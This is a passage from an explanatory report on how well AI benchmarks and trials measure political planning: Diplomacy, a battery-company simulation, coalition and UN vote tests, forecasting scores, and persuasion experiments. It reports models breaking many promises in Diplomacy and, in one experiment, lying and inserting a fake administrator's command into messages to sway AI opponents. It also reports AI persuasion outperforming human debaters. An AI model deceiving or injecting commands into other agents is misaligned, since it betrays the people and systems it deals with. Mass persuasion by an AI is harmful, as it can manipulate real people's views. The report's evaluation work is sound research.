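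The improvement has two sources. Some changes made the task easier to read. In replays of single rounds, for example, Devstral-Small gave more successful orders when a short list of possible moves followed the long one, and also when the prompt left out the record of earlier orders. Changes like these bring out an ability the model already has. But the instruction to attack is strategic advice that people worked out by watching the model lose, so with the third version, some of the strategy came from the researchers.

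The need for coaching hardly matters for a safety test, because a person who misuses a model can coach it too. It matters more for a charity that wants to know whether a model would give it good advice, since the charity may not know what coaching the model needs. It also affects comparisons between models, because small models gained the most from better prompts, and so the gap between them and the large ones depends partly on how much work the tester puts into the prompts. Duffy and colleagues used simple prompts for their main ranking to avoid steering the models, but even those told them to expand aggressively and avoid passive moves.

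### Running a battery company

Allen and McDonald built a benchmark from Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player runs a battery company for eight simulated years. About 80 per cent of the company's initial revenue comes from an established technology and 20 per cent from a new one. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two technologies. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established product whatever the player does. Research on the new technology may bring very large returns, but only after several years of steady investment.

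The researchers tested 34 models, 21 proprietary and 13 open. They changed the names of the company, its products and its markets to discourage models from recalling a solution they had read about. This was worthwhile because four of six models described the simulation and how to win when asked about it by its real name, but none gave relevant advice when asked about the renamed version.

For comparison, Allen and McDonald used the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American university, though they acknowledge that the comparison is loose. The students played outside class during a course about this kind of dilemma, and some of the later ones may have used a chatbot despite instructions not to.

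Models from 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the students. Several from early 2025 beat the student average. Of these, o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The later models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 fell below the students, although they were stronger than their predecessors on most other tests. They tended to make high profits from the established business and neglect the new technology. In one run, GPT-5 paused all research on the new product, and its stated reason was the long wait for results.

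How bad this is depends on the score. The composite is the plain average of three measures:

*C* = (*P* + *R* + *E*) / 3

*P* is total profit, *E* is the new product's revenue in the final year, and *R* is total revenue excluding that amount. Each is scaled from 0 for the worst run in the data to 1 for the best. Nobody told the models or the students that they would be scored on these measures or that the measures counted equally. The default prompt asked only for "the requested strategic decisions".

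Suppose, with invented figures, that a cautious model scores 0.8 on profit, 0.3 on revenue and 0.1 on the new product, while a balanced one scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. With equal weights, the balanced model averages 0.53 and the cautious one 0.40. If profit instead gets more than 60% of the weight and the other two measures split the rest equally, the cautious model scores higher. An owner who wanted cash might well choose such a weighting. Equal weights also favour growth more than they seem to, because revenue and the new product's final sales were strongly correlated across the AI runs (0.76).

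Allen and McDonald warn that the composite depends on its weights and should be read together with the three separate measures. They do not report a ranking with other weights, so it is unclear how many places would change. In their defence, maximising profit from a declining product is not clearly a good strategy, because it typically leaves the company weaker after eight years than at the start.

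Two further checks complicate the finding that newer models do worse. In the first, the prompt stated the goal, which was to earn as much revenue as possible from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly. The models that had previously done best got much worse, because they overspent on the new product and were fired in the simulation for their losses. Newer models generally did better than older ones with this prompt, although the average score was lower, so the reversal appeared only when the models had to choose their own aim.

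The second check removed the firing rule. In the standard version, a manager can be fired for several reasons, including missing a sales forecast by half in one year or losing money three years in a row. Several of the newest models lost revenue because the simulation fired them early. o3-mini succeeded largely because its cautious prices kept it in the job, and it often invested very little in the new technology. Without the rule, o3-mini dropped noticeably in the ranking, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, came first. Most other models kept roughly the same positions, and GPT-5 and o3 still earned good profits but little from the new product.

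The best-supported finding is narrower: several leading models from 2025, when left to choose their own priorities, favoured the existing business over an uncertain new one. That preference would be a real fault in an adviser to people who are unsure what they want, but it is much weaker evidence that the models had become worse at strategy in general. The project's results website, *BBB Benchmark*, also describes steady improvement followed by a recent regression. The paper's latest runs date from December 2025, so the finding may not hold for models released since.

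The simulation also has no other players. Customers and competitors follow fixed formulas, so the AI can't persuade, bargain with or betray them. The simulation tests long-term planning under uncertainty, which a political planner needs, but not the ability to deal with people.

### From agreement to results

Many negotiation tests end when the parties agree. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) instead follows each agreement until its effects appear. Six simulated countries trade over five years and can negotiate once a year. If two countries sign a deal on tariffs or market shares, the program checks that the terms are possible and puts them into effect. Each country's result is an index of growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and the supply of critical goods.

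A deal affects countries that did not sign it. Suppose a country buys 20 per cent of its cobalt from A, 50 per cent from B and 30 per cent from C, and then agrees to buy 40 per cent from A. The program reduces the other two shares in proportion, multiplying each by 60/80, so B falls to 37.5 per cent and C to 22.5. A buyer can also receive less than it agreed to buy. If two buyers with equal priority have each agreed to take 60 tonnes from an exporter that can produce only 90, each gets 45 tonnes.

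Agreement rates did not predict results well. A language model prompted to reason step by step reached agreement 75 per cent of the time but finished with an index of 57.1. TACTIC, an agent that Kong and colleagues designed for the task, reached an index of 68.8. It records the results of earlier deals and adjusts its approach accordingly. Over 20 games in a row, its final index rose from 58.2 to 73.2.

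The same team built both the test and the agent that does best on it, which weakens the comparison. TACTIC's improvement also depends on playing the same kind of game repeatedly, and the residents cannot practise on 19 council votes before the one they need to win. The basic point is still useful for politics. A councillor's promise to support the lane is worth little if the engineers have no staff to build it, and a test that measured only whether the residents won the promise would not detect that problem.

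Other measures from games record behaviour without showing whether it helped. Duffy and colleagues had an AI judge identify promises in the negotiations and check whether the player kept them. On average, models broke between 35 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 per cent (Kimi-K2) of their promises. These rates include failures to act as well as dishonesty. Promises to support another player's units were among those broken most often, and support orders are among the hardest for models to get right, so some of the apparent betrayals may have been mistakes.

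The same distinction applies to crisis wargames, in which models play governments in a military confrontation. A 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, for example, measured propensity by scoring how far such models escalated. Escalation may get a government what it wanted or lead it to catastrophe, so a wargame tests strategy only if it also scores whether the player reached its goal without unacceptable losses.

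### How much carries over to politics?

These games all restrict what a player can do. Diplomacy allows free conversation, but the software lists the legal moves. The battery company's manager submits 14 numbers a year, and a TradeWar agreement has to fit a fixed form. Designers restrict moves because a program can't calculate the effects of a move they never imagined. In politics, though, a good planner often succeeds by finding an option that nobody had listed, such as a six-month trial when the council expected to vote yes or no. The games therefore test how well a player chooses between options much better than how well it invents them.

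Known rules are a problem mainly for Diplomacy. Players submit their orders in secret, so nobody can be sure beforehand that an attack will succeed, but everyone can work out exactly what any given set of orders would produce. The battery simulation and TradeWar hide more. In the first, players have to infer how customers will respond, and in the second, each country's targets and minimum terms are private. Even so, in both cases the designers decided which strategies would work. The battery simulation exists to teach that established companies should invest in new technology early but not recklessly, so a high score partly shows agreement with that lesson. Kong and colleagues are open about this, describing TradeWar as a controlled benchmark and not a predictive simulator. (Simulations of legislatures and voters try to get closer to real behaviour.)

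AI opponents are a more serious weakness, because a model can beat them by methods that would fail against people. In one experiment, Duffy and colleagues had a model play Turkey, which every other player regarded as an enemy, and try to improve relations in a single phase of talks. Mistral-Small played all the other countries. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had little success, and lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Inserting a fake administrator's command into a message, which would not work on a person, succeeded 31 per cent of the time.

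A model also plays differently depending on its opponents' strength. As France, Kimi-K2 threatened Devstral-Small's Italy, got everything it asked for and invaded anyway. In another game, as Turkey against o3's Russia, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended its position, and it had lost its last supply centre by autumn 1905. These two games were chosen as illustrations, but they are a reason to doubt that a high average against six weak opponents predicts success against a strong one.

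Duffy and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They chose identical opponents, a single country and a fixed final year to reduce cost and variation, and they recommend human and more varied AI opponents for future work. Tests against people are possible, since Cicero had already played against them, but they are slower and more expensive.

Skill at games may still be relevant to politics, since both require working out what others want, deciding whom to approach first and preparing for betrayal. But none of these studies compares a model's score with its success at a real political task. Their only outside comparisons are with other tests of AI, such as Chatbot Arena and a set of science questions.

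A weaker check is convergent validity, which here means whether models that do well at one strategy game also do well at others. The little evidence on this is mixed. o4-mini did well both at Diplomacy and in the battery company. o3 had the highest average of the twelve models at Diplomacy but scored below the average MBA student in the battery company. The two tests differ in many ways, so o3's uneven results could have several causes, including the battery company's unstated goal. A residents' group that chose its adviser by one of these scores could easily have chosen a different model by the other.

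## Can simulated politics and past events show whether a plan would work?

To bring a test closer to real politics than a board game or a simulated battery company, researchers can have AI systems play real parties and officials, or they can check whether a model predicts past political decisions. In a simulation, researchers can run the same vote with and without a plan, but the voters are artificial. Past decisions came from real people, but each happened only once, and its outcome may be in the model's training data.

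### A simulated vote in the European Parliament

*PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests coalition drafting using 2,225 European Parliament records from 2009 to 2022. The model receives an issue, the positions that two, four or six party groups took in the debate, and each group's randomly assigned share of the seats. It must write a resolution that reaches a set goal, such as a two-thirds majority. Unlike a Diplomacy player, it gets no list of legal moves and has to invent the proposal itself.

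An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, estimates each group's support for the draft on a scale from 0 to 9, where 6 means that at least 60 but under 70 per cent of its members would vote in favour. If group *i* holds a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the seats and the judge gives it a score of *u<sub>i</sub>*, the draft's total support is:

*u* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>*

The draft wins a simple majority if *u* is at least 5 and a two-thirds majority if *u* is at least 6.67. In another version, one group has a veto, so that group's own score must also reach 6. Two more versions have no vote, and the model has to raise either the support of the least satisfied group or the combined support of all groups.

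One example concerns falling milk prices. The largest group has 50 per cent of the seats, and half of its members support the draft. Two groups with 20 per cent of the seats each support it by 90 and 70 per cent, and the smallest, with 10 per cent of the seats, by 30 per cent. Total support is therefore:

0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 60 per cent

That is enough for a simple majority but not for two-thirds. The draft would have passed if support in the largest group had risen from 50 to 64 per cent, or if every member of the smallest group had supported it.

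Zhang and colleagues compared the models with two simple rules, adopting the position of a randomly chosen group and adopting that of the largest group. The table shows the share of drafts that passed, including results for the two strongest models from 2025.

| Who wrote the draft | Simple majority, 2 groups | Simple majority, 6 groups | Two-thirds, 2 groups | Two-thirds, 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
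| Random group's position | 56% | 56% | 29% | 14% |
| Largest group's position | 80% | 73% | 45% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87% | 93% | 52% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 90% | 53% | 58% |

With two groups, the models did only slightly better than copying the larger group's position. With six groups, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached the two-thirds threshold more than twice as often as copying did. This is good evidence that it can combine several positions in one text, at least in the judge's view. The researchers suggest that two groups were harder to reconcile because the study always used the two that disagreed most.

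Drafts that passed usually had the largest group's support, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can't unite smaller groups. But they don't compare the models with human negotiators, and anyone would struggle to pass a draft without the support of a group that holds nearly half the seats.

These results depend on the judge's accuracy. When the researchers had it score about 41,800 real party votes, its scores correlated at 0.83 with the actual results, and its errors had a standard deviation of 1.90 points. That is accurate enough to compare models over thousands of drafts, but not to decide a close vote. In the milk example, the draft scored 6.0 and needed 6.67. If the errors for the four groups are independent, the total has a standard error of about 1.1 points (1.90 × √(0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²)). If the errors are also unbiased and roughly normal, a draft with that score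 has about a 27 per cent chance of really having enough support.

The researchers also checked the judge on 100 model-written drafts, and its scores differed from those of human annotators by 1.61 points on average. Half of the 20 annotators had a background in AI and half were law students. The check therefore shows that informed readers broadly agree with the judge, but it doesn't show that a party would have voted as they expect.

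The test also gives the model a fair statement of what each side wants, which residents who want a bus lane would have to work to find out. A councillor may hide how little she would settle for, or oppose the lane in public for reasons unrelated to buses. Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to simulate the European Parliament, and *PoliCon* is best read as a test of drafting a compromise when everyone's position is known.

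### Rerunning a coalition negotiation

After the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, three parties formed a government: N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated their coalition talks and compared the result with the real agreement.

The researchers trained a separate version of Gemma 3, a small open model, on each party's manifesto. They trained each version first to speak as the party and then to prefer partisan answers to neutral ones, because ordinary chatbots tend to concede too easily. Another agent played the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks, and redrafted the agreement over four rounds. The agents covered 22 policy areas, and the researchers ran the negotiation three times.

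A second AI model then looked for each simulated provision in the real agreement. On average, 9.9 per cent were present, 35.9 per cent partly present and 54.2 per cent absent. Many of the absent ones contained invented details, such as budgets, percentages and deadlines. A few contradicted the real agreement, including a plan to strengthen Unia, Belgium's equality body, which the real coalition decided to wind down.

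These figures are hard to judge because the researchers give no simple baseline. The parties' manifestos already contained many promises that ended up in the real agreement. Of the simulated provisions taken straight from a manifesto, 52.8 per cent were at least partly present in the real agreement, compared with 24.7 per cent of those the agents made up during the talks. Copying promises from the three manifestos without any negotiation might have done about as well. The best sign that the talks added something is that provisions combining several parties' positions matched slightly more often, at 58.9 per cent.

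Van Mulders and colleagues also measured influence by tracing provisions back to the parties. N-VA came first in all three runs, with 40 per cent of the influence on average, which fits its real position as the largest party. But the formateur was a copy of the N-VA agent instructed to be neutral, and the researchers had told it each party's voting power. In early tests with an untrained model as formateur, moderate parties did better even though the model had the same information. A strategist using the simulation to decide which party to approach first could therefore get a different answer by changing the model that played the formateur.

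### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

Social scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. Since the 1970s they have built agent-based models, programs in which many simulated individuals follow rules and their actions together produce larger patterns. Critics objected that the individuals were too simple and that the rules mostly reflected the modeller's assumptions. Language models seem to remove the first objection, because a simulated councillor can now remember, change her mind and argue in fluent English.

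Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies of this newer kind and found that the second objection remains. Many researchers checked only whether the behaviour seemed believable. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, report that 15 of the 35 studies relied on plausibility alone. Larooij and Törnberg judged that even the most rigorous checks did not show that a simulation was accurate enough for its intended purpose.

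Believability is particularly weak evidence when the simulated person is a language model, because these models are especially good at producing believable text. The simulated member who worries about parking could give a convincing speech about parking and then vote in a way the real member never would.

The errors can also bias a test of a plan. Larooij and Törnberg cite findings that models exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a social group. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews which found that simulated people converge on an "average persona" and react to small changes in the wording of the instructions. If all seven simulated council members converge on the same reasonable persona, one good argument may persuade them all. Any plan that contains a good argument would then look strong, even though the real residents need four votes from people who differ.

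Simulated people can also be too stubborn. Le and colleagues had AI agents play ten governments, companies and other parties affected by the 2022 US controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Over ten rounds the agents sent one another 270 arguments, and no agent changed its position. In a related experiment, 13 agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese member. When the researchers instructed each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction produced the difference, so the result would mainly show a planner what the agents had been told to do, rather than whether such a deal was possible.

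A simulation can produce the right result for the wrong reason. Larooij and Törnberg point out that several different mechanisms can explain the same overall pattern. Suppose a simulated council rejects the bus lane by four votes to three, as the real one did, but the simulated members vote with their parties while the real ones were worried about the budget. A plan to get outside money for the lane would then fail in the simulation but might well succeed in the town.

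One reasonable defence of simulation is that every planner relies on assumptions about how other people will react, and nobody validates a campaign manager's assumptions either. A simulated council might still help the residents by raising an objection they had overlooked, which requires only that some of its objections be realistic. But ranking two sound plans requires the simulated members to respond to each plan as the real ones would, and none of these studies has shown that they do.

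*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for a robustness audit as a minimum check. For the bus lane, an audit might reword the descriptions of the members, use a different model to play them and run the vote many times. If quiet talks beat a public campaign only with one model and one wording, the result is weak evidence about the council. A simulation that passed the audit could still be wrong, since different models may misrepresent how councillors behave in the same way.

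Some simulations are meant to study AI agents themselves. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of agents sharing a limited resource survived more than twice as long when they elected leaders. This finding is useful to people who build groups of agents, but it is not evidence about how human voters respond to a campaign.

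### Predicting what happened to real policies

Le and colleagues built GPS-Bench because few simulations had been compared with real events. It contains 1,233 policy instruments, such as bills, laws and regulations, most of them about AI. People annotated 679 cases using cited evidence. An AI model labelled another 4,235 records, which are used only for training in the main results. Cases from before 2024 are available for training, and the test cases date from 2024 onward.

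The benchmark scores three predictions: whether a measure passes, which of 34 kinds of organisation or group it affects, and whether each of them gains or loses. The last two are closer to planning than the first. The residents would want to know that a bus lane affects delivery firms and that those firms expect to lose.

Simple accuracy is a misleading score for predictions of whether bills will pass, because most bills fail. Of 558 AI-related bills in the US congressional records that Le and colleagues used, only 14 became law, so a forecaster who always predicted failure would be right 97.5 per cent of the time. They therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of passed measures that the forecaster gets right and the share of failed measures that the forecaster gets right. Someone who always predicts failure scores 0 on passed measures and 1 on failed ones, for a balanced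 accuracy of 0.5.

| Information used to predict passage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the jurisdiction, without a language model | 0.86 |
| The bill | 0.80 |
| The bill and events that led up to it | 0.89 |
| The bill and a discussion among simulated actors | 0.96 (contaminated) |

The rule in the first row, which uses only the jurisdiction, is the baseline for the others. It beat a language model that was given the bill, because whether a measure passed depended heavily on where it came from. When the model was also given earlier events, it beat the rule by three points. Le and colleagues report the 0.96 only as an upper bound because information about the outcomes had contaminated it.

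In a stricter test on 329 US bills, the models received only the titles, because the summaries had revealed the outcome of most US bills. Balanced accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. Titles contain little information, and an experienced lobbyist might also do poorly with them. Still, GPS-Bench offers little evidence so far that language models can predict whether a law will pass.

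The predictions about gains and losses are more encouraging. Le and colleagues score them by F1, which combines precision *P* (how many of a model's positive answers are right) and recall *R* (how many of the true cases it finds):

*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The score is the average of this measure for gains and for losses. A model that considered all the affected parties together scored 0.77, while always giving the more common answer would score 0.39. When a separate agent played each party, the score fell to 0.65. Letting the agents revise their answers after seeing one another's did not help (0.64), and three rounds of discussion raised the score only to 0.70, still below that of the single model.

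Le and colleagues think the separate agents did worse because gains and losses are relative. A rule that restricts online platforms may help consumers and regulators, and an agent that considers only its own interests can miss this. Agents also tended to predict that a policy would affect them when it did not. The main predictor was GPT-3.5, a 2023 model that the researchers chose for its early training cutoff, so the scores don't show how well current systems would do. Two 2024 models also did better when they considered everyone together.

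A political plan depends heavily on predicting what each party will do, so the most relevant result for a planner is in the appendix, where the researchers tested whether models could predict 15 types of action, including lobbying, litigating, complying and supporting. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an F1 of 0.25, compared with 0.12 for predicting that everyone complies. It also almost never recognised when a party had taken no public action. Predicting that shopkeepers will dislike a bus lane is apparently much easier than predicting whether they will petition, sue or do nothing.

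### Votes in the Security Council

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built UNBench from United Nations Security Council records from 1994 to 2024. Models must pick a likely co-sponsor for a draft resolution, predict each country's vote, predict whether the Council adopts the draft, and write the speech a country would give afterward.

The first task is close to choosing an ally. GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the best of those tested, picked the right country from two candidates 72.6 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance, and from five candidates 46.4 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. It predicted individual countries' votes better than the whole Council's decisions on adoption, with balanced accuracies of 0.823 and 0.677.

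The voting records are lopsided. The Council adopted 1,880 of the 1,978 drafts in the adoption task, about 95 per cent. In the voting task, only 16 of 17,430 votes were against. Rejected drafts and votes against are rare probably because diplomats seldom bring a draft to a vote until they know it has enough support. If so, most of the political work is over before the record begins. When a country makes a concession in exchange for an abstention, the record includes the concession in the text and the abstention in the vote, but not the deal that connects them.

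Le and colleagues acknowledge that GPS-Bench has the same limit, because public records cover lobbying, lawsuits and statements far better than private negotiation. In the bus-lane case, the minutes would record four votes in favour, but not that somebody had realised settling the budget question would win two of them.

### What a forecasting score means

ForecastBench avoids some of these problems by using events that have not happened yet. According to TakeOverBench, it contains more than 1,000 questions about real events, which its makers generate automatically and update regularly. It measures accuracy with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, the score is:

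*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives the bus lane a 70 per cent chance of passing. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25 every time.

The Brier score rewards honesty about uncertainty. If the event's true probability is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect an average score of:

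*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right comes from the event's unpredictability, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the lane's true chance is 30 per cent, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 50 per cent has an expected score of 0.25. This gap is small compared with how much a single score varies by chance, so it takes many questions to tell good forecasters from mediocre ones.

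TakeOverBench's scale runs from the worst forecaster in the data to the best, so GPT-5's 23 per cent does not mean that it got 23 per cent of the questions right. If the conversion is a simple linear one, the formula is:

100 × (*B*<sub>worst</sub> − *B*) / (*B*<sub>worst</sub> − *B*<sub>best</sub>)

In an invented example, the best forecaster has a Brier score of 0.08, the worst has 0.24 and a model has 0.20. On a scale that puts the worst forecaster at 0 per cent and the best at 100, the model gets 25 per cent. If a new forecaster enters with a score of 0.40, the model rises to 63 per cent even though its forecasts have not changed. The percentage shows where the model falls between the best and worst forecasters, so it does not measure skill on a fixed scale.

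All of the top ten entries, including GPT-5, had a crowd's forecast to work from. OpenAI's o3 scored 20 per cent with the forecast and 8 per cent without it, using otherwise the same kind of prompt, and GPT-4.5 scored 21 per cent with it and 6 per cent without it. TakeOverBench lists no score for GPT-5 without the forecast or for the crowd itself, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-5 improved on the forecast or would have done better by copying it.

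By April 2026 the score was seven months old, and many stronger models have come out since GPT-5, so it is a poor guide to how well AI forecasts now. But even a perfect score would leave a larger question open.

### From forecasting to planning

A plan's value is the chance of success with it, *p*<sub>1</sub>, minus the chance without it, *p*<sub>0</sub>. An ordinary forecasting question, such as whether the council will approve the lane by June, is about neither of these. The forecaster doesn't know what the residents will do, so the answer mixes the two. If they follow the plan with probability *a*, the correct forecast is:

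*F* = *ap*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*)*p*<sub>0</sub>

Suppose *a* is 50 per cent. If the plan raises the chance of approval from 30 to 60 per cent, the correct forecast is 45 per cent. The correct forecast is also 45 per cent if the plan makes no difference and the chance is 45 per cent either way. Two forecasters with these opposite views would give the same answer and receive the same Brier score, even though only one of them would give the residents good advice about whether to pursue the plan.

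Forecasting skill is still relevant. A model that mistakes a hostile council for a friendly one will plan badly, and one that can't estimate a councillor's likely vote will struggle to estimate how a concession would change that vote. Poor forecasting is therefore some evidence of poor planning, but good forecasting is weaker evidence of good planning, because a forecaster can do well by knowing how often such proposals pass. The jurisdiction rule in GPS-Bench, which can't give advice, reached 0.86 this way.

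Conditional forecasts come closer to what a planner needs. The forecaster estimates how likely approval is if the residents run a public campaign and how likely it is if they don't. The difference seems to show how much the campaign would help. Once the residents decide, the tester scores the forecast whose condition came true and cancels the other. A forecaster who did well on many such questions would have shown some skill at predicting outcomes both when people take an action and when they don't.

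Past events can be misleading evidence of whether a plan would work, because people choose their plans for reasons. In an invented example, half of all councils are friendly to bus lanes, half are hostile, and residents usually campaign only when they expect opposition.

| | Friendly council | Hostile council |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without a campaign | 70% | 20% |
| Approval with a campaign | 80% | 30% |
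| Share of groups that campaign | 20% | 80% |

A campaign raises the chance of approval by ten points on either kind of council. But most campaigns target hostile councils, so only 40 per cent of the groups that campaign win, compared with 60 per cent of those that don't. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of council it is should forecast a 40 per cent chance with a campaign and 60 per cent without one. Both forecasts are correct and would score well, but the residents would wrongly conclude from them that campaigning lowers their chance of approval by 20 points.

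Test designers can reduce the problem by describing the council in more detail, so that less of the reason for the residents' choice stays hidden. They can remove it by having the residents choose by coin toss, because the choice then carries no information about the council. But residents who have spent a year working on their bus lane may not agree to a coin toss.

Conditional questions, like most of the games, don't test whether a model can invent options, because the question writer supplies them. *PoliCon* does test this, but it has to rely on a simulated vote to determine whether an invented option worked. A designer could combine the two methods by having a model propose options and good forecasters estimate each option's chance of success. The grades would then be only as reliable as the forecasters' understanding of untried plans.

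### When the model already knows the ending

Leakage occurs when a model knows the answer to a test item from its training data or the test materials. It affects every test built on past events. A model that has read about a vote can recall the result instead of predicting it, and its score will look like political insight.

Le and colleagues checked for leakage by asking models about six outcomes from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, answered all six correctly. GPT-3.5 answered four correctly, although its training data supposedly ended in September 2021. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, or the official date may be wrong, so an early cutoff doesn't rule out leakage. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered only one correctly but still reproduced many later events in another test, so failing these questions doesn't prove that a model is free of leakage.

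The test materials can also reveal the answer. The bill summaries in GPS-Bench did, even though the researchers removed phrases such as "signed into law". A description written after the event tends to focus on what turned out to matter. If a case study of the bus lane spends three paragraphs on the member who worries about the cost, a model can guess that she was important without understanding the council.

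Leakage is hard to measure. The agents in *Digital Pantheon* ran on Gemma 3, which was released years after the 2019 Flemish agreement, so they might have been repeating it from their training data. But only 4 per cent of the provisions they made up during the talks were fully present in the real agreement, which suggests that they had memorised little of it. The judge in *PoliCon* might likewise have memorised how the European Parliament voted. Measured against human annotators, its errors were only slightly larger on newly written drafts, so memorisation probably explains only part of its accuracy.

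The simplest remedy is to test an older model, which is less likely to know the outcome. But people no longer use such models, so their scores are of little help to a charity or a safety researcher who wants to know about current systems.

Researchers can test newer models on past events by disguising the case, as Allen and McDonald did when they renamed the battery company. A famous political dispute is harder to disguise, because the details that make it recognisable are often the ones a planner needs. Researchers can also change the facts, as Zhang and colleagues do when they reassign the seats in the European Parliament, so that a model gains little from remembering the real vote. But the altered vote never took place, so an AI judge has to supply the result used for scoring.

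Testing predictions about events that have not happened yet rules out leakage from training data. ForecastBench does this, and it is practical for questions that resolve within weeks. Legislation takes longer because, although a bill's passage has a known date, a bill that fails may stay pending for up to two years until the legislature adjourns. Le and colleagues found only three measures that had clearly failed after their main model's training data ended, too few for a proper test. They have therefore stored 68 predictions about pending measures, which they plan to score after the current US Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

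Researchers can check forecasts by waiting, because Congress will pass or drop those bills whatever a model predicts. They can check a plan for the bus lane this way only if the residents carry it out.

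## What can trials with real people show?

In the invented example of friendly and hostile councils, campaigning looked harmful because residents mostly campaigned where they expected opposition. A randomised trial removes this distortion by letting chance decide who campaigns. If half the councils are friendly and half hostile, random assignment will put roughly the same mixture in each arm of the trial. The groups that campaign will then win 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 per cent of the time, and the others 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45 per cent. The ten-point difference is the campaign's true effect, and the researchers can measure it without knowing which councils were friendly.

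Chance makes each arm a fair picture of how the other would have done under the opposite treatment, though only on average.

Most trials test a single step that a plan might contain, such as a message or a short chat. This is because researchers need many separate cases, a result that arrives fairly soon, and a treatment that they can give to some people and withhold from others. Conversations meet these conditions easily, but a trial of campaigns to win council votes could need hundreds of campaigns in each arm.

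### Conversations that change minds

The largest trials with current kinds of AI system concern persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political opinion, before and after the chat. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

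A chat with GPT-4.5 moved opinions 3.6 points further, or about 52 per cent more, than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after chats with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added just 0.43 points on average. That information consisted of things like age, party and initial opinion, so the small effect doesn't show that understanding the individual hardly matters. In the bus-lane case, the useful fact about one council member is that she usually votes with another, which a demographic profile wouldn't include.

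*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

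| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers next coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching did not measurably improve their results. The debaters matched the AI system only when the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. The limits cut its checkable factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation.

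The number of claims a persuader made predicted the persuader's effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI system's lead therefore seems to come from how much it can write in ten minutes rather than from strategy.

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a control conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence. However, the conversations were in text, and canvassers may do better face to face.

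Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on whether people chose to donate again. A persuasive conversation may therefore have little effect on a vote held months later.

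The researchers supplied the issue and the method, the website assigned the participants, and nobody asked the AI systems to think about timing. Each conversation presented only one side, and no opponent replied the next day. A residents' group, by contrast, has to decide whom to approach first and what to do when the shopkeepers answer. It also needs four particular votes, so a high average effect on strangers may not help if the member who worries about parking is not persuaded.

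### From opinions to signatures

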